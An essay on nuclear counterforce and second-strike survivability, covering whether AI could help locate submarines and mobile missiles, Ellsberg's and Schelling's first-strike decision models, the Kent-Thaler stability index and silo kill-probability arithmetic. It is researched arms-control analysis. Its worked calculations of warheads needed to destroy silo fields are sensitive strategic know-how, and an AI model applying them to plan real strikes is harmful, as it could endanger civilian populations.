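# Counterforce incentives and whether AI could disarm second-strike nuclear forces

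## What counterforce and a secure second strike are

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, while a countervalue attack targets cities and industry. For about sixty years, the major nuclear powers have mostly assumed that a counterforce attack on one another would leave the victim with enough weapons to wreck the attacker's country in return. A state's second-strike force consists of the weapons it expects to still have, and be able to use, after absorbing an attack. A disarming first strike, also known as a splendid first strike, is one that leaves the victim unable to retaliate at a level the attacker would find unacceptable.

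No state has ever tried a counterforce strike against a nuclear-armed opponent. The subject is being discussed again because artificial intelligence (AI) might help with tasks that long looked hopeless, above all finding mobile missiles and hidden submarines. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a state far ahead in AI has to temper its demands as long as a rival can retaliate. Without the threat of retaliation, that limit would disappear. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on anything Moscow cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

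### Telling the terms apart

Counterforce and countervalue strikes differ in their targets, though they may use the same weapons. A warhead aimed at Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines, is counterforce, while the same warhead aimed at Lyon is countervalue. Counterforce strikes can also kill many civilians. Île Longue lies across the water from the city of Brest. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press point out in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that any large counterforce strike during the Cold War would have produced enough fallout to cause millions of civilian casualties.

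A first strike opens a nuclear war by attacking the other side's nuclear forces, and a second strike is the reply with whatever weapons survive. First use is a broader term. Pakistan, for example, openly intends to use nuclear weapons if a large Indian conventional invasion threatens to overwhelm it. Firing one short-range nuclear missile at an armoured column would be first use, but it would not be a first strike in this sense because India's nuclear arsenal would be untouched.

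Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, by destroying or intercepting some of them. It can fall far short of disarming the enemy, as Britain's forces show. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that Britain has about 120 warheads available for use, about 40 of them on the one submarine at sea at any given time. An enemy that destroyed all the others would remove two-thirds of the warheads that could hit it, which would limit the damage substantially. But it would still face 40 warheads of about 100 kilotons each, and few governments would accept that outcome.

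Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. It applies to pairs of states, so a country can be in it with one rival but not another. The United States and Russia are the standard case. The United States and North Korea are not in it. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that it has an operational nuclear warhead for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and no North Korean attack could stop the United States from retaliating. Lieber and Press think analysts invoke MAD far too readily, assuming a 1970s-style stalemate between states whose situation does not resemble it.

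### Where the idea came from

In the late 1950s, most people who wrote about the bomb thought that owning it was enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere argued that the Soviets would be insane to attack even if they had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. But Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, calculated in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that a given bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving an attack on that scale, even if the ten bombers were at separate sites, in shelters that could withstand a blast anywhere outside the bomb crater. Deterring an attack requires the ability to "strike second", which a state can lack even if it owns many weapons. *Foreign Affairs* printed the essay in 1959, and the distinction soon became common vocabulary.

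Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, built these ideas into force planning. By early 1962, according to the US Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, planners started with aiming points, worked out the number and yield of warheads that had to reach them, and then sized the force, allowing for what an enemy first strike would destroy. In public, McNamara at first favoured military targets. In *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), he told a graduating class in Michigan that the goal in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". The speech caused a furore because people feared that a limited nuclear war would be more likely to happen, and he soon moved to "assured destruction". By his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of 1967, the test was whether the United States could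 absorb the total weight of a nuclear attack, on its retaliatory forces as well as everything else, and still destroy the attacker.

Planners still targeted weapons. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson gave the strategic forces two jobs, to deter attack and, if deterrence failed, to limit the damage to American and allied society. The second job calls for targeting enemy missiles, since a missile destroyed on its launcher can't hit a city. Rivalry was another reason. Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2021) show that neither superpower was willing to be "inferior" and that both sought an advantage despite mutual deterrence. There is also a legal and moral reason. US policy forbids deliberately targeting civilians, which leaves the enemy's forces as the obvious targets. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear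 Tripolarity*, want Washington to reconsider that rule.

### How weapons survive an attack

The two classic ways to protect a second-strike force are hardening and concealment. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center adds redundancy, or having many weapons of several kinds, so that one enemy success does not eliminate the whole force.

Hardening is meant to protect a weapon even when the enemy knows where it is. The missile sits underground in a reinforced silo, where only a very close explosion will destroy it, so its survival depends on how accurate the attacker's warheads are. When guidance was poor, an attacker had to use many warheads on each silo and could still expect many silos to survive. Missiles in silos are also easy to guard and communicate with, and they can be fired within minutes.

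Concealment protects mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile. A mobile launcher would not survive a blast that a silo would withstand, so it relies on the enemy not knowing where it will be when the warhead arrives. That is harder to determine than where it was when a satellite last passed over. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between continents, long enough for a truck to drive many kilometres. Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) are much better hidden. They can stay submerged for months, in water that is nearly opaque to radar, across tens of millions of square miles.

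Moving weapons around is politically difficult. Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that convoys of missile trucks on European roads would raise grave questions for allied governments, and Winter-Levy similarly says the United States has no road-mobile missiles today because the public would not tolerate them.

Bombers fit neither method well. On the ground they are easily damaged and their bases are known, so they survive by spreading out over more airfields or by being in the air during an attack. Staying in the air is expensive. According to congressional testimony, American bombers averaged 31 flying hours in a 732-hour month, about four per cent, including flights without bombs. Wohlstetter noted a widespread impression that a third of the force was always aloft and armed. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers at their bases in 2025, and over the year Russia moved many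 of the rest to other airfields.

The main dispute in this field is whether hardening and concealment still work. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better accuracy has undercut hardening and that a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment. Neither development depended on AI. They had already modelled a surprise US attack on Russia in 2006, using the same methods Cold War analysts had used to demonstrate stalemate, and found that the attack could destroy even Russia's arsenal. A review of the article in South Asian Voices, an online policy magazine, raised the objection that some weapons would probably survive and that the victim would fire them. The review also shows how much geography and money matter. India is acquiring the satellites and accurate missiles that a counterforce attack would require, while Pakistan lacks the space-based surveillance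 to search a country of India's size.

### Which states rely on which weapons

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Stockpile" means warheads the military could use, excluding retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Stockpile | Land-based missiles | Submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 ICBMs, in silos and on trucks | 13 SSBNs | 60 bombers |
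| United States | 3,700 | 400 ICBMs, all in silos | 14 SSBNs | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 475 ICBM launchers (about 340 silos, the rest mobile) and 300 shorter-range mobile launchers, a third of them with a nuclear role | 6 SSBNs | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | None | 4 SSBNs | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | None | 4 SSBNs | None |
| India | 190 | 88 launchers | 3 SSBNs | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 launchers | None operational | 36 |
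| Israel | 90 | 50 launchers | 5 diesel-electric boats, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | Several types, numbers uncertain | None operational | None listed |

These numbers are less certain than they used to be because New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Estimates for China's new silos also differ. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, whereas SIPRI's press release for the same yearbook, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), puts the number in the hundreds.

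The size of a stockpile matters less to someone planning a disarming strike than where the usable warheads are. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles, roughly 970 of them on submarines, so disarming it is mostly a problem of finding submarines. Russia has more warheads on land-based missiles, some 890, than at sea, where it has 700, so an attacker would have to deal with silos, trucks and submarines together. China has only 72 warheads for its submarines and keeps most of its warheads in storage, apart from their launchers. Perhaps 34 are on deployed forces at any time, though that is changing. Pakistan stores all of its warheads this way, and Israel probably does too, which makes the storage sites and the roads out of them targets as well.

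Britain is unusual because its whole secure force on an ordinary day is one submarine. An attacker would have only that submarine to find, but failing to find it would leave the whole secure force intact.

Readiness varies just as much. Of the roughly 4,000 deployed warheads in the world, 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Kristensen and Korda note that a modern submarine-launched missile fired from close to an enemy's coast arrives much sooner than an ICBM. The missiles that make one side's second strike secure can therefore look to the other side like first-strike weapons, even though the submarines' owners usually defend them as purely retaliatory.

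### The argument that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can focus on the hurdle where the force is weakest. Lalwani and Winter-Levy, speaking to 80,000 Hours, name three ways AI might help an attacker: destroying the whole arsenal at once, disabling nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and building missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. NC3 consists of the sensors, people and links through which leaders detect an attack and order a response. The argument below covers these three possibilities and whether anyone would dare to rely on them.

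1. AI helps an attacker locate the victim's nuclear weapons, including mobile launchers and submarines on patrol, all at the same time.
2. The attacker can destroy those weapons almost simultaneously, before their crews can move or fire them.
3. If some weapons survive, the attacker can block the order to retaliate, or intercept the missiles in flight.
4. The attacker can be confident enough beforehand that this will work to carry out the attack, or to make a threat of it believable.

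If all four hold, a state with sufficiently advanced AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival, or get its way by showing that it could.

An attacker can sometimes make up for a shortfall at one step with a better result at another. With a poor missile defence, it would have to destroy almost every launcher, and even a very good defence would let it miss only a few. An American SSBN can carry 20 missiles, normally with four or five warheads each, so a single overlooked submarine could launch 80 to 100 warheads. Disabling the command system would not remove the need to find the weapons, because they would still exist and the victim's officers would be working to restore contact with them.

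The targeted country can respond by adding decoys, moving its forces more often or adopting launch on warning, which means firing before the attack lands. So each premise has to hold despite these countermeasures, and how quickly AI improves matters as much as how good it eventually gets. AI could help the attacker in two ways. It could make better use of existing sensors, for instance by combining sonar, magnetic and satellite data to detect a faint trace of a submarine. It could also invent new methods of detection or attack, which are much harder to assess because there is no design to examine.

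An attacker needs both the capability to disarm its opponent and confidence that the strike would work. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knows, with complete certainty, where every Chinese nuclear weapon is. Would the president believe it? An attacker could have a plan that would succeed and still have no way to know that without trying it. Coercion is harder still because the victim must also believe the threat, and the evidence most likely to convince it would also reveal weaknesses it could fix.

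## Why a state might want to strike first

Even a state that could disarm a rival would need a reason to take the risk. Writers on nuclear strategy discuss four motives, some of which require a much less effective attack than others.

Damage limitation matters most when leaders think they can no longer avoid war. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, Loss (2019) doubts that AI can guarantee a successful disarming strike, but warns that leaders who expect an imminent attack might settle for a "good enough" one.

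A state that has no other reason to fight can still strike first if its leaders fear that a rival is about to attack. They may expect that attack because they think the rival fears one from them. A strike launched in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent is called pre-emptive.

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects a rival to become more dangerous later, even though the rival is not about to strike. In ten years the rival may have more weapons or better-hidden ones, and the state would rather fight now. States have used preventive force against nuclear programmes that had not yet produced a weapon, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Some writers now apply the same reasoning to a rival's AI programme.

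A state that pre-empts has to act within hours, on incomplete warning data, against an enemy that may already have sent its submarines to sea and its missile trucks out of their garrisons. A state planning a preventive attack can choose a day when tensions are low and more of the submarines and trucks are at their bases. A preventive attack is therefore more likely to succeed, but the state has weaker evidence that it is necessary.

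Finally, a state may want a first-strike capability purely for bargaining. A rival that expects to fare much worse in a nuclear war may back down in a dispute, so the state could get what it wants without launching an attack.

### The arithmetic of striking or waiting

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote down the choice in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He compared three outcomes for each side: no war, a war it starts, and a war the other side starts. From these he derived a "critical risk", the chance of being attacked above which a calculating leader would rather go first. A version that separates success from failure needs five quantities:

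- p, the chance that the strike disarms the rival
- V, what the attacker gains if it does
- D, the damage from retaliation if it doesn't
- q, the chance that the rival strikes first if the state waits
- D', the damage in that case

If peace counts as zero, striking is worth pV - (1-p)D on average and waiting is worth -qD'. Striking beats waiting when

pV - (1-p)D > -qD'

If a state wants nothing from its rival, V = 0, and if it would suffer equally in either kind of war, we can set D = D' = 100. The rule then reduces to q > 1-p. If a strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, the expected damage from attacking is 10, and the expected damage from waiting is higher once the state believes the chance of being attacked is above 10 per cent. Other assumptions change this threshold a lot.

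| Situation | p | V | D | D' | Strike if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Strike as likely to fail as to work | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Strike almost sure to work | 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Small prize for winning | 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Failed strike still halves the retaliation | 0.9 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 5% |
| No hope of disarming, but damage halved | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

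In the last row, the strike has no chance of disarming the enemy and can only limit damage. It becomes worthwhile once leaders think war is more likely than not, and if they think war is certain, any reduction in damage justifies it. The value of the prize, V, also matters. In the basic case, once V exceeds about 11, even a state with no fear of being attacked would strike.

Ellsberg measured the fear of attack over a period of time, and the length of that period separates pre-emption from prevention. A 10 per cent chance of attack this week is an emergency. But a 1 per cent chance each year adds up to more than 10 per cent after eleven years, so under the rule a state with a 90 per cent strike should attack a rival it considers 99 per cent likely to keep the peace in any given year. This is a reason to doubt the rule over long periods.

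### How one side's fear raises the other's

So far q has been a fixed number, but the rival is making the same calculation. If it sees that its opponent's threshold has fallen to 10 per cent, it has more reason to expect an attack, and so more reason to strike first.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this loop in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling imagines a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to shoot, or because he thinks the homeowner expects him to shoot, and so on.

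That chain of suspicion might not drive two rational players into war. In Schelling's model, each player gets 1 for peace, 0 if both attack at once, h for a successful surprise attack and -h for suffering one. If h is below 1, neither player gains by starting a war. But each also has a known chance, P, of attacking anyway, through irrationality, misjudgment or accident. Waiting is better as long as the other player's P is below 1 - h. If h is 0.5 and both players have a P of 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking 0.40, so both wait. If P rises to 80 per cent for both, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack.

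The players' fears of each other do not spiral here. Either the basic danger is large enough to make one of them attack, or both can see that it isn't and have no reason to fear each other's fears. But one dangerous player is enough to cause a war. His opponent will attack in self-defence, and the dangerous player, knowing this, will attack too, even if he would have preferred to wait.

In Schelling's analysis, mutual fear spirals only when it changes the probability of an attack and not just the decision whether to attack. Nervousness can do this, as when two armed men each become more likely to shoot because the other is twitching. So can a divided government, where a majority for war becomes more likely as the outside danger grows. His most useful case is a fallible warning system. Its operators can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with given equipment, reducing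 one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid will usually accept more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to do the same.

The risk of attack depends greatly on how strong this reaction is. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 2 per cent, plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both chances climb to 3 per cent, then 3.5, and settle at 4. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20 per cent. When a first strike works 90 per cent of the time, the threshold for launching one is 10 per cent, so with the stronger reaction, a risk of accidents would give each side a reason to attack deliberately.

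Both sides would be better off if they agreed to be slower to act on warnings of attack, but Schelling saw that such a deal is hard to enforce because inspectors can't see each side's instructions about how long to wait before believing its radars. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system, or visibly limit its own ability to launch a surprise attack. Automation could make the problem worse. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect states to take more risks with autonomous systems when they fear for their ability to retaliate, and those are the states where a false alarm is most dangerous.

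Ellsberg used his version to argue against basing unprotected American missiles in Europe, which could weaken deterrence even though more missiles would seem to strengthen it. The Soviet Union could destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would hardly change the damage it suffered if it struck first, but they would greatly increase the damage it suffered if the United States did. The Soviet threshold for striking first would therefore fall. The American threshold would fall too, because the missiles would make an American first strike more effective, and Moscow would then have more reason to expect one.

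### Kent and Thaler's measure of stability

In his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the retired air force general Glenn Kent complained that Cold War planners compared the losses from starting a nuclear war only with the losses from peace, which were zero. Kent thought that leaders in a crisis would also consider the expected losses from waiting, which are the losses from going second multiplied by the chance of having to (qD' in the decision rule). In 1989, he and David Thaler, a research assistant at RAND, built a measure around this term.

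Kent and Thaler assumed that an attacker would strike the most rewarding targets first: submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, missiles in silos, and last the wide areas where submarines patrol or airborne bombers might be. Each stage uses up some of the attacker's weapons and destroys some of the victim's. The weapons each side has left then determine how much damage it can do to the other's population, industry, leadership and armed forces, with each additional weapon adding less damage. Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 weapons could damage about 80 per cent of what the United States valued but only about 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union valued, because American targets were more concentrated.

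Next they turned damage into cost:

cost = damage to oneself + 0.3 × (1 - damage to the enemy)

If each side loses 70 per cent of what it values, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The weight of 0.3 reflects an assumption that leaders care more about saving their own country than about hurting the other. Users of the method can change this weight, and it would be zero for a leader who cared only about survival.

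The index divides each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios. It runs from 0 to 1. If neither side can limit damage by striking first, both ratios are 1 and so is the index. If going first would cost each side 0.60 and going second 0.80, each ratio is 0.75 and the index is about 0.56. If either side could start a war at no cost to itself, the index would be 0, however secure the other side's position.

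Kent found the late Cold War balance fairly robust, since neither side could do much to protect itself by striking first. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, concluded that the types of weapons and how they were deployed mattered more than their number, so cuts alone could reduce stability. For instance, reducing the number of submarines without keeping a larger share at sea would remove some of the weapons that are hardest to attack. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide missile defences built in competition with the other side's offensive forces would generally reduce stability. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by a force that a first strike had already depleted.

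Kent also argued that sending submarines to sea and missile trucks out of their garrisons early in a crisis is stabilising, because it leaves less to gain from a first strike. That is correct by his index, but the index covers only the forces. Kent deliberately left out stress, bad information and misread intentions, which he assigned to the broader problem of crisis stability, and the same movements can look like preparations for an attack. The index therefore measures how strong the incentive to strike first would be, but not how likely a state is to act on it.

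### Objections to the model

The decision rule treats waiting as a single gamble, but a government that waits today can still strike tomorrow, and a strike can't be undone. Suppose a state puts the chance of being attacked at 20 per cent and the chance that its own strike would succeed at 90 per cent. The expected loss is 10 from striking now and 20 from waiting. If the state would learn of three in four planned attacks in time to strike first, with the same chance of success, the expected loss from waiting falls to 6.5. Economists make the more general point that delay is more valuable when an irreversible mistake would do more harm, though Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that the prospect of moving second reduces that value. In this example waiting is better only because of the warning, so the problem of Schelling's seagulls applies again.

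Nobody has shown that leaders maximise expected value, and Ellsberg claimed only that his framework was "a machine for asking useful questions". Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, describe nuclear crises as intensely personal events in which individual judgment and accident matter more than the balance of forces. A president who is told that a strike has a 90 per cent chance of working may think mostly about the 10 per cent chance that it fails. But departures from calculation can start a war as well as prevent one. Ellsberg's reasons why deterrence might fail even when the calculation favours waiting include impulsive leaders, mistaken estimates and subordinates acting without authority.

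*Rethinking Armageddon*, a report by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, treats the nuclear taboo, the tradition of non-use since 1945, as something to preserve. In the model, the taboo adds a penalty for striking. If that penalty is 10 on the same scale, the threshold in the basic case doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. The 10 is a guess, and the taboo would probably weaken in the situation that matters, when leaders believe the other side is about to break it. It would also do less to stop an attack with conventional weapons.

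Horowitz and colleagues cite an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". The rarity of such wars counts against any theory in which frightened states routinely shoot first, but it is weaker evidence about a state with a 90 per cent chance of disarming its rival, because hardly any state has been in that position. The model also predicts restraint when p is close to zero, and Horowitz and colleagues think the threat of mutual destruction did lead Washington and Moscow to give pre-emption a smaller place in their war plans. The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a more telling case, because the Soviet force was still small. American officials discussed a first strike on it, as Loss notes, but Kennedy did not order one. One case can't settle much, but it suggests that the real threshold is higher than the simple rule implies.

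### Leverage without an attack

In a dispute between nuclear powers, each side can raise the risk of war and hope that the other gives way. Matthew Kroenig's *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), a defence of nuclear superiority, argues that the side that would suffer less in a war can accept more risk, and so tends to win the dispute. A counterforce capability reduces what its owner would suffer, so it can help in negotiations even if the owner never seriously considers using it.

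Suppose a dispute is worth 20 to each of two states, and in a nuclear war the stronger would lose 30 and the weaker 80. Standing firm makes sense for a state as long as the chance of war is below its stake divided by the sum of its stake and its loss from war. That limit is 40 per cent for the stronger state and 20 per cent for the weaker one, so the weaker state should back down first. But if the dispute is worth 80 to the weaker state, its limit rises to 50 per cent and the stronger state should back down. Much of the argument about leverage is over whether the difference in forces or the difference in stakes is usually larger.

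Preble and Ruiz think the stakes decide the outcome of a nuclear crisis. In their view a state needs enough survivable weapons to retaliate, and anything beyond that provides "only the illusion of leverage". A threat to start a nuclear war over something less than survival is hard to believe, and more likely to provoke defiance than compliance. They and Kroenig draw opposite conclusions from the same crises. In 1962 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But Kennedy also promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, concessions that are hard to explain if the American advantage was decisive.

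Preble and Ruiz also cite figures from the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. States with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent succeeded in 16 per cent of their attempts at coercion, compared with 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that nuclear weapons don't guarantee successful coercion, but it doesn't show that they make coercion fail, since nuclear powers may make harder demands. The figures are also of little use for predicting how a state would fare if it could remove a rival's existing deterrent. One of Preble and Ruiz's theoretical objections, that Kroenig contradicts himself by emphasising both counterforce and expected deaths, is weak because destroying enemy weapons is how a state would reduce deaths among its own people.

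Their argument is strongest when a state is protecting its own territory, and they limit it to that case. The United States also promises to defend allies, and for decades people have asked whether it would risk Boston to defend Berlin. If a president could greatly reduce the damage to Boston, that promise would be easier to keep, and allies and enemies would find it easier to believe. This is probably the best case for wanting a counterforce capability short of a disarming one, but it works only if the reduction is large. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *When the world's at stake*, a 2023 War on the Rocks article, that Chinese and Russian forces are and will remain too survivable for a first strike to meaningfully limit damage to the United States.

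Acton worries more about how such targeting affects the other side. A capability built for bargaining has the same missiles and sensors as one built for attack, so a rival can't tell from the weapons which one it faces. During a conventional war, when American forces might already be hitting radars and air bases, Chinese or Russian leaders could conclude that their nuclear weapons were next. Official explanations might help a little. But according to Preble and Ruiz, the Pentagon's policy chief told senators in March 2026 that the administration did not intend to conduct a nuclear posture review, the usual public statement of what American nuclear forces are for.

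## The arithmetic of destroying an entire arsenal

Ellsberg's comparison needs a value for p, the chance that a strike disarms the rival. Analysts calculate p from the chance that a single warhead destroys a single target. Most published calculations start with missile silos, which can't move but are very hard to destroy.

### One warhead and one silo

Two distances decide the result. The lethal radius is how close a warhead must explode to wreck the silo, and it shrinks as engineers build harder silos. The median miss distance, which missile engineers call the circular error probable, is the distance from the aim point within which half the warheads land. If the misses scatter around the aim point in a bell curve, then

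kill probability = 1 - 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)^2)

When the lethal radius equals the median miss distance, a warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, because half of all warheads land close enough. The chance rises to 94 per cent when the lethal radius is twice the median miss and to 99.8 per cent when it is three times. It falls to 16 per cent when the lethal radius is half the median miss.

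Accuracy matters more than yield because a warhead's lethal radius grows only as roughly the cube root of its yield. If a warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo, doubling its yield increases the lethal radius by about a quarter and raises the chance to 67 per cent. Halving the median miss distance instead raises it to 94 per cent. Achieving that with a bigger bomb would take eight times the yield.

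Real missiles have improved by more than this. Lieber and Press estimate in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief based on their 2017 article, that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. If we ignore malfunctions, the formula implies that the lethal radius rose from about 0.4 times the median miss to 1.8 times. Achieving this through yield alone would have required warheads about 120 times as powerful. They attribute the improvement to better guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position at launch, since an error in that position carries through to the target.

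### Two hundred silos

A disarming strike has to destroy every target, or nearly every one. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 silos, and each result is independent of the others, two silos survive on average and the chance that none survives is only 13 per cent. Against ten silos, the same weapons would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. For the same chance against 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent on each silo, or one failure in 1,900.

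No missile is that dependable, so planners assign several warheads to each silo. Suppose 90 per cent of warheads arrive and explode, and each one that explodes has a 94 per cent chance of destroying its silo. Each warhead then has about an 85 per cent chance overall.

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Chance of destroying a given silo | Silos surviving, on average | Chance that none survives |
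|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 84% | 31 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 400 | 97.6% | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 600 | 99.6% | 0.8 | 47% |
| 4 | 800 | 99.94% | 0.1 | 89% |

With two warheads per silo, the attacker destroys almost 98 per cent of the missiles and is still almost certain to face retaliation. The strike would be remarkably successful at limiting damage, but it would fail to disarm the victim if a handful of missiles were enough to deter. Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp, writing in the correspondence *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), thinks that even a single accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough.

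How much of its arsenal an attacker must use depends on how many warheads each missile carries. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was developing MIRVs, warheads that ride on the same missile and fly to separate targets. One Soviet missile might then destroy several American missiles, each carrying several warheads, which Bunn and Tsipis described in 1983 as a double advantage. Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of their silo-based missiles with a fraction of its warheads. The United States now has about one warhead on each of its 400 silo-based missiles, so an attacker that aimed two at each silo would use 800 warheads to destroy 400.

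Even in the worst case, losing the silos would not have disarmed the United States, because land-based missiles were only a quarter of its strategic forces. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, notes in *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008) that the submarines and bombers could each have destroyed more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value. Critics of the SALT II arms treaty argued that these weapons could hit cities but not silos, so a president who used them would invite the Soviet Union to destroy American cities with its remaining missiles, and might prefer to do nothing. These critics accepted that a president could retaliate but doubted that he would.

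### When failures have a common cause

The table treats each warhead's success or failure as independent of the others. In a real attack, many of these outcomes would be correlated. Leitenberg (2026), in a long history of American counterforce, lists the constraints on such an attack, including reliability, bias in accuracy, the hardness of silos and the victim's chance to launch first. Each of these can affect hundreds of warheads in the same way.

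Sometimes that helps the attacker. Suppose the attack can fail only if the victim's warning system works and all 200 missiles leave their silos in time, and that this has a 1 per cent chance of happening. Two missiles still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 13 to 99 per cent. The attacker now faces a small chance of retaliation by all 200 missiles instead of probable retaliation by one or two.

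A flaw shared by all the attacker's weapons is worse for the attacker, because extra warheads don't help. Suppose it aims enough warheads at each silo to have a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying it, which gives a 98 per cent chance of destroying all 200. If there is also a one in ten chance that the warheads have an unnoticed defect, or that the silos are much harder than anyone thought, the overall chance falls to about 88 per cent. Adding more warheads of the same kind can't raise it above 90 per cent.

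The clearest example is bias, a guidance error that pushes every warhead the same way. The formula holds if misses scatter around the target, but bias moves the centre of the scatter. Test flights reveal such errors only if they resemble wartime flights. The United States fires its test ICBMs west from California across the Pacific, but in a war with Russia its missiles would fly north. Lieber and Press acknowledge that jamming and bad weather can also reduce accuracy in wartime. If the lethal radius is three times the median miss and every warhead works, an attack with one warhead on each of 200 silos leaves 0.4 silos standing on average. If jamming doubled the median miss for every warhead, 42 would survive.

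The 13 per cent figure illustrates how an attack with a high average success rate can still have a low chance of destroying every target. But the actual chance depends on how failures cluster, which is the part of the problem an attacker knows least about in peacetime.

### The 2006 model of an attack on Russia

In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) applied this kind of calculation to a whole arsenal. They argued that American forces had steadily improved since the Cold War while Russia's had eroded. Russia had 39 per cent fewer long-range bombers than the Soviet Union in its last days, 58 per cent fewer ICBMs and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines. They modelled a strike with 2,890 American nuclear weapons against 799 targets, or between three and four per target, and found that the United States had a reasonable chance of destroying every Russian weapon that could reach it.

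The result depends on surprise. Lieber and Press assumed that Russia was at its peacetime level of alert, with submarines in port, bombers crowded on a few airfields and mobile missiles in their garrisons. They also assumed that American forces had reached full readiness without Russia noticing, and that Russia could not launch its missiles before the first warheads landed. They acknowledged that an attack on an alerted Russian force would still probably fail.

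Podvig objected straight away in *Open to question* (2006), calling their assumptions about the state of Russia's forces questionable. The percentages are also a weak guide to survivability, because they measure how far Russia's arsenal had shrunk from its enormous Soviet size, not how much of the remainder an attacker could destroy.

James Wirtz of the US Naval Postgraduate School made the more damaging criticism, in the same set of letters as Sauer. In his view, the assumptions about alert levels and warning decided the outcome before the modelling began. Wirtz wrote that if Russia had the same advantages, only the American submarines at sea would survive. He also thought that a crisis serious enough to tempt a president to strike would probably lead Russia to disperse its forces, which would remove the opportunity.

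Lieber and Press replied that none of the letters questioned their finding that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. They took the criticisms to be about politics. That is fair for the accuracy and reliability figures, but I don't think it answers Wirtz's point.

The model shows that the United States could probably have destroyed Russia's arsenal if the weapons had stayed in place, but it provides little evidence about how likely that was.

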